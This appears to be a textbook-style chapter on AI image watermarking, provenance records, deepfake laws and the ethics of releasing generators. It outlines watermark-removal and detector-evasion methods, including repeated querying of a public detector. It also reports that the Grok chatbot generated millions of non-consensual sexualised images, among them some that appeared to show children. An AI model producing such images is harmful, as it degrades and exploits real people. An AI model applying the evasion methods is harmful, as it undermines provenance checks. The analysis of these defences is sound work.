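Google announced SynthID in August 2023. Its image version marks pictures after they are generated, so Google can use it with any generator. Gowal and colleagues give this flexibility as a main reason for the design, since a mark tied to one model would require a new detector for each model and version. Checking an image is also faster than with Tree-Ring, because it doesn't require running a diffusion model backwards. They expect speed to matter increasingly as websites come to check most of what people share.

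The system trains an encoder f and a detector g to solve

min over f, g of E[loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image and τ is a random alteration, such as cropping or compression. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit, ε. Unlike HiDDeN's objective, this one has no penalty for marked images that an adversary recognises. Google trains the system separately to carry a payload, which can be used to distinguish between models or users.

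Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version offered to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the strongest alterations. The table shows the share of marked images that each system then detected.

| Watermark | Payload in bits | Random strength | Strongest setting | Strongest combinations of alterations |
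|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 32 | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | 256 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100 | 79% | 69% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72% | 67% | 27% |

StegaStamp's marks always survived added noise and compression, but only about 25% survived changes to the picture's geometry. They were also the most visible. In a separate test, people looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures without knowing which was which. StegaStamp raised the number of reported flaws the most, and SynthID-O the least.

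SynthID's lead over the other systems is large, but Google ran the test, chose the alterations, and had probably trained SynthID on similar ones. The test covered everyday damage but not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

Even so, a watermark suits mass screening much better than a deepfake detector does. If one upload in ten carried the mark, a check of a billion uploads would find nearly all of the 100 million marked pictures and wrongly flag about 900,000 others, based on the figures for the strongest alterations. About 99% of the flagged pictures would carry the mark.

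Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). By October the total was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These figures imply that Google was marking more than 500 million new items a day.

That month Google also opened its detector to the public. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. People make about a million checks a day with Google's tools, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

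If the detector finds no mark, the picture may still come from another company's generator or an older one, or heavy editing may have destroyed the mark. A mark doesn't prove that the scene is invented either, because Google's tools also mark real photographs edited with AI.

Attackers could use a public detector to help remove a mark, by altering a picture and rechecking it until the mark is no longer found. According to Rijo, Google's site shows only whether it has found a mark, limits daily checks and bans automated ones. These restrictions make the detector much less useful for training a network to remove marks, but they also stop outsiders from using it to screen large collections.

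### Signed records of where a picture came from

A company can also attach a signed record to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. These records, called Content Credentials, describe how a picture was made and edited.

The camera or program that makes the picture computes a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the picture. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and uses a public certificate to check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the holder of the key signed this record for this exact picture.

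The record may still be misleading. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a generated picture. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues add in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) that a record can confirm which tool made a picture without showing who misused it. They propose hiding a signed user identifier in each generated picture and decoding it only if a classifier flags the post as harmful. This would help investigators, but it would also let the company identify anonymous users, and a false alarm could expose an innocent one.

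Records are also easy to lose, because many platforms discard them when they compress uploads. According to a summary by the marketing company Makeinfluence, the research organisation RAND argued in a June 2026 analysis that it is unrealistic to expect every program and website between the camera and the viewer to preserve them. Instagram, for example, can read a record at upload and show a label, but copies downloaded from Instagram lack the signed record.

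A watermark can partly make up for this, because its payload can hold a number that points to a copy of the record in a database. Software can then recover the record after a platform has removed it. But common digital signatures take at least 512 bits, too many for SynthID-O's 136-bit payload, so the watermark itself is unsigned and easier to forge.

### Removing, forging and avoiding marks

No known watermark withstands every attack. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues at Harvard gave a general reason in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). Marked pictures must be a tiny share of all good pictures, or the detector would constantly flag unmarked ones. If an attacker can keep making small random changes without lowering the quality, the picture eventually becomes a nearly random good picture, which almost certainly has no mark. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality reliably and that the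 changes can reach most good pictures. The final picture may also differ from the original in ways that matter to the attacker.

Attackers have had considerable success against published watermarks. The winners of a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google can update its detector when it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

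Someone who forges an AI company's mark on a real photograph can make genuine evidence look fake. Gowal and colleagues describe one defence, which stores a compact description of every generated picture and accepts a mark only if the picture also matches a stored description. This requires a very large database, and false matches become more common as it grows.

Forgers can avoid watermarks by running an open-weight model on their own computers and either removing the marking step or choosing a model that never had one. Watermarks are therefore most useful for recognising pictures made by people who are not trying to hide their origin. These include many misleading pictures, such as jokes that other people share as news.

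### How often platforms show a label

Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested whether platforms act on these marks and records. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 posts, about a third.

A second test, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

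Incompatible methods explain some of the failures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta's image generator used a simpler form of metadata instead of Content Credentials. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of the generator's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. These tests involved no attempt to deceive the platforms, which would probably miss more deliberate deepfakes.

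### Marking laws in December 2026

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put a record in each file's metadata and to add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people. Platforms must check for the record and label the post if they find it. If they find no record, but the user says the content is AI-generated or the platform detects signs that it is, they must label the post as possible or suspected AI content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months.

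In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026, as BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported. An EU regulation adopted that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but gave companies whose generators were already on the market only until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

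Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking method. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Under the summer's regulation, however, following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire. The software-readable mark does little by itself for ordinary viewers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a company can fully meet its duty while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

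California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but the state postponed it to 2 August. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their images, video and audio must carry a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and the company must offer a free tool for recognising its own output. Ten days after the law took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. The law does not require a company's tool to recognise competitors' marks, which may be one reason most chatbots weren't checking for labels.

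From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to check for provenance records and show users what they contain, a duty that Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not impose on platforms. The state will forbid websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that do not mark their output. The EU's marking duty already covers open-source systems. Neither law can make models that people have already downloaded mark their output.

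## The ethics of making, publishing and releasing generators that can be misused

Nobody can withdraw a generator once people have downloaded it, so its makers have to consider misuse before they release it. Debates about misuse often fail to distinguish four acts. Researchers may build an attacking system to expose a weakness, publish how it works, or release its code or trained weights, and someone may then use it on people.

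### Four acts with different risks

CT-GAN, which adds or removes tumours in medical scans, shows why making, publishing and releasing a generator each need a separate justification. Mirsky and colleagues had to build it to find out whether radiologists would notice a forged tumour, and building it in a laboratory harmed no patient. Publishing the result gave hospitals a reason to digitally sign their scans, but it also let criminals learn that the attack works. Releasing the trained weights would add little to that warning and would save an attacker most of the work. Altering a real patient's scan to deceive a doctor would be wrong whatever the researchers had published.

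Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, similarly distinguish three hazards. An attention hazard gives people a harmful idea, such as using a cloned voice for fraud. A data hazard gives them models, training data or code that they need some skill to use. A product hazard gives them finished software that anyone can use. The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice cloning reduces the attention hazard, but it may also delay defences, because phone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is worried.

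In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released pix2pix, a GAN that turns one kind of image into another, such as a sketch of a shoe into a photograph. In June 2019, Vice reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous creator, who said he had based it on pix2pix, withdrew it within days, but copies had already spread. Pix2pix had many good uses, and its developers could not have foreseen every bad one, but DeepNude's only purpose was to make fake nudes of people without their consent.

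### Restraint and openness

In the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage and 25 colleagues urged AI researchers to let the risk of misuse influence what they study and publish. Their suggestions included assessing risks before publication and sharing some work only with selected people.

Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that research leads to malicious use only if malicious people learn of a method, turn it into something they can use, and find it worth continuing to use. Face2Face, which transfers expressions between faces in video, had existed for three years by 2019 without becoming an easy-to-use product, and they argue that this made harmful use much less likely. They call the process an "access ratchet" because access generally only increases. Delay can still be valuable, even if the method eventually becomes widely available, because it gives others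 time to prepare.

They also list obstacles to restraint. Two harmless pieces of research may be dangerous in combination, and progress may come in steps so small that no single one seems worth withholding. Some legitimate goals, such as convincing dialogue, are also useful for manipulation. Researchers who hold back may lose out to others who don't.

Supporters of openness argue that defenders need fakes to train detectors, that secrecy rarely lasts, and that outside scrutiny finds flaws. There is good evidence for the first argument. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, and reported that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternatives.

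Secrecy also did not last for GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy that August, before OpenAI released the original in November. The case for scrutiny is strong in steganography, where Bauer and colleagues could break an earlier diffusion scheme because its designers had published it.

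### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that AI researchers borrowed many of these arguments from computer security. Someone who reveals a flaw in a program helps its maker write a patch, often within weeks. The patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to every user. Other fields lack such a remedy. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks.

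AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to replace. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited the habit of recognising people by voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders could have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they are able to use it, and whether a good defence exists and can spread easily. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else would soon have published the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

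SteganoGAN, which hides large messages in images, does fairly well by these criteria. Its developers released code and trained models, so many people could use it, but known malware authors and spies had little need of it. The SADBench tests suggest that a detector must be trained on SteganoGAN's own images, and the release let defenders make them. A platform can install such a detector for all its users at once, or disrupt messages by compressing every upload. Publication therefore probably helped defenders at least as much as attackers. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a provably secure scheme, because no number of examples would help anyone detect it.

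Releasing StyleGAN's weights is harder to justify. State agencies could have trained a face generator themselves, but most scammers could not. Once Nvidia released the weights, scammers needed only enough skill to run the model, and a public website of generated faces removed even that requirement. Defenders did not need the weights, because Nvidia also published 100,000 sample faces, which are enough to train a detector.

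The defence was also harder to spread, because people are used to trusting profile photos and even trained viewers make many mistakes. Nvidia's release of the weights therefore probably helped misuse more than defence, though this is less certain for its paper. Shevlane and Dafoe's method leaves out benefits other than security, and many artists and scientists made good use of StyleGAN. The identified harm was also limited, since few Twitter accounts used GAN faces.

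Nvidia took more care with StyleGAN3 in 2021. Before releasing the code, it gave forensic researchers in an American defence programme images to test their detectors on. This gave defenders time to prepare while keeping most of the benefits of openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They base this on examples and reasoning rather than counts of attacks, so it supports examining each release rather than a general rule against publishing.

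### The detection dilemma

Publishing a detector can also help forgers. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe a trade-off in which giving more people access to a detector makes it easier to evade. They wrote the paper after three workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies, universities and human rights work.

A detector's exposure can be divided into five levels. At the highest, anyone can download the trained detector and use it as a discriminator to train a generator. At the next, anyone can have the detector check as many files as they like. At the three lower levels, researchers publish the design but not the weights, a company lets selected users make a limited number of checks, or an organisation keeps the detector to itself.

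Unlimited checks can let a forger defeat even a very accurate detector. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger could get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate after trying 1,000 variations of a fake on average, assuming each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. Random changes to the same video may all fail for the same reason, while a targeted attack may need far fewer attempts. A platform also lets forgers test its detector when it labels or removes posts immediately, because they learn the result.

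Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a small group of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and save them for the most consequential cases, while journalists and civil society groups would get weaker versions with limits on their use. They also want app stores to require generators to mark their output, which would deal with most casual forgers. Google makes a similar compromise by letting the public check for its SynthID watermark but capping daily use.

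Restricting access to detectors has two drawbacks. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave organisations in poorer countries without useful tools. It also prevents outsiders from finding out how bad a detector is. Independent tests have repeatedly found much lower accuracy than developers reported, and a newsroom that unknowingly relies on a poor detector may be worse off than one with none. It would therefore be sensible to give independent testers access even when the public has none.

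### Consent and sexual deepfakes

Detection can only help when the harm comes from deception. Suppose a student makes a realistic nude picture of a classmate, labels it as fake and sends it around the school. Everyone already knows that she didn't pose for it, so even a perfect detector wouldn't help her. He has still used her body for other people's entertainment without her consent, and she still has to face everyone who saw it.

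Philosophers disagree about what makes sexual deepfakes wrong. In 2020 Carl Öhman described the "pervert's dilemma": most people think private sexual fantasies are permissible, so it is hard to explain why making a deepfake that nobody else ever sees would be wrong. He argued that the wrong becomes clear only when we consider deepfakes as a social practice that degrades women. In 2021 Adrienne de Ruiter argued that people have a right to object when others manipulate digital images of their face or voice, because these are closely tied to their identity.

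Öhman's account explains why it matters that nearly all known victims are women, while de Ruiter's explains more directly why a single victim of either sex has grounds for complaint. A digital picture also differs from a fantasy in practice, because someone can steal or share it.

A satirist doesn't need a politician's permission to mock him, and requiring consent for every deepfake would protect the powerful from criticism. The case for requiring consent is much stronger for sexual images, which contribute little to public debate and do severe harm.

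### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable people online. If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. Threatening to publish such a picture carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

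The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure. They aren't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, which gives them a reason to remove images before checking whether they are unlawful.

Three features limit the protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), all seven offences concern publishing or threatening to publish, so making and keeping a deepfake is not an offence under the Act. The offences also cover only pictures that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones, although an obvious fake can still humiliate someone. Finally, the removal rules mention "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes.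 The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read this as excluding deepfakes, but also gives good reasons for the opposite reading, including that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

### Grok and the regulators

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the resulting images publicly from its own account, so viewers could tell they were fake without a detector.

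The scale far exceeded that of earlier deepfake apps. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The German broadcaster DW puts the total at about three million in less than two weeks and names Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among the victims. Tens of thousands of the images appeared to show children. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics analysed a sample of posts from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women.

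According to the law firm Katten, British law treats an AI-generated picture that a user shares like any other post by a user. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether X had protected people from illegal content. Within three days, X said that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

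After X introduced its measures, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material was still on Grok's platform.

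The regulators have moved slowly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by mid-October the regulator had narrowed its case to illegal content but had not issued even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission had also not decided its case by early December.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Europe already had the law it needed. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, but the missing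 assessments support her view that new rules will achieve little without enforcement.

### Bans on nudification tools

The newest laws cover the tool as well as the person who publishes the picture. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that companies also can't sell general AI systems that lack adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection.

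Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen rejected labelling as a remedy for this harm, saying that removing content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

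The ban had little visible effect in its first days. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), citing an article in WIRED, reports that Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular nudification websites and found nine accessible from at least two EU countries. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, so the test harmed no real person. Eight sites removed at least some of her clothing, and six undressed her fully for free. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. These results come too early to judge the ban, but they show that its effect depends on what regulators, app stores and search engines do next.

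Minnesota banned nudification apps in 2026 and allowed victims to sue the companies behind them. A court refused a request from xAI, Grok's developer, to block the law (Sunil, 2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps*). Britain has gone further than the Take It Down Act by making it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images. These laws will be hardest to enforce against people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

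### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of deepfakes can also do harm, because it helps liars dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Ovadya and Whittlestone mention two cases from 2019 or shortly before. Soldiers in Gabon used claims that a video of the president was fake to justify a failed coup, and similar claims helped clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

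In a study published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real political scandals and then of invented responses from the politicians involved. When the scandal appeared as text, a false claim of misinformation won the politician more support than an apology or silence, but such claims were largely ineffective when participants saw a video. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

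The experiments found evidence of the liar's dividend for written reports but little for video, which is what deepfakes imitate. But they took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and people may now be quicker to believe that a video is fake.

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote doubts that deepfakes threaten knowledge as gravely as many writers claim. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), he argues that people have always trusted recordings partly because of social norms, such as the rules that news photographers follow and the penalties for breaking them, and not only because recordings were hard to fake. People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century, yet photography remained useful as evidence. He concludes that the problem is mainly social and that technical remedies have received too much attention.

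This argument is persuasive for established news organisations, which risk their reputation if they publish a fake. It is weaker for a video of police violence that a frightened witness posts anonymously. Viewers know nothing about the witness, and the officers in the video have a strong reason to call it fake.

### The cost of a false accusation

Detectors can increase the liar's dividend when they make mistakes. In October 2023 the Israeli government released a photograph of a burned body, and a free detector called AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. Many people online used the result to dismiss the photograph. Hany Farid, a forensic researcher, examined it and found no sign that AI had made it.

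False alarms matter even where fakes are fairly common. Suppose a newsroom checks 100 pictures from the public, five of them fake, using a service with the same error rates as Neural Defend in the VendorBench test. The service would probably flag all five fakes but also 13 or 14 real pictures, so nearly three quarters of the pictures it flagged would be real.

People can make the same mistake without software. In 2021 prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused Raffaella Spone of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, and news media worldwide repeated the story. The prosecutors later dropped the claim because they could not prove the videos were fake. A jury convicted Spone of harassment over messages she had sent, but much of the public already knew her as the "deepfake mom".

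A missed fake and a false accusation harm different people, so a single error rate is not enough to choose a detector's threshold. A bank checking a new customer can ask for another document if its detector is wrong, but a witness whose evidence of a crime is dismissed may not get another chance. Leibowicz and colleagues say that detectors cannot currently confirm that a recording is genuine and should be only one part of a verification process.

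### Steganography for dissidents and criminals

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not the fact that someone sent it. That fact alone can endanger a dissident in a country where the police question people for using encrypted apps. Steganography can hide the conversation itself. In 2010, researchers at Georgia Tech presented Collage, which hid messages in photographs and other posts on ordinary websites so that people could get around censorship. To stop this, a censor would have to block the whole website or examine every post.

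Hiding the existence of a conversation also protects criminals and spies. A court can order a phone company to hand over a suspect's call records, but investigators can't apply for an order about a conversation they don't know exists. When the FBI arrested ten Russian agents in 2010, it said that some had exchanged messages with Moscow by hiding them in pictures on public websites.

How often either group uses steganography is unknown, because successful use goes undetected. After press reports in 2001 that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on eBay, Niels Provos and Peter Honeyman of the University of Michigan examined two million images from the site. Their detector flagged more than 1% of the images as suspicious, but they found no hidden messages. They searched for only a few hiding methods and had to guess the passwords, so they could have missed messages from a careful sender.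 Their result is still good evidence that hidden messages were not common there, and it shows that a search can place many innocent people under suspicion.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions give some reason to think that better steganography helps dissidents more than ordinary criminals. Malware authors can already manage with crude methods, but a dissident may face a government that can afford the best detectors, so an improvement matters more to her. The argument is weaker for spies, who face equally capable opponents and can pay for their own research.

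Detection research is equally hard to assign to one side. A company can use a steganalyser to stop malware or document theft, and a censor can use it to find dissidents. But a published detector also lets someone sending hidden messages test her method before she relies on it. HiDDeN's messages, for example, seemed safe only until the steganalyser had access to the trained network. A sender who didn't know that could wrongly believe she was safe, and she would have far more to lose than the researchers who designed the scheme.
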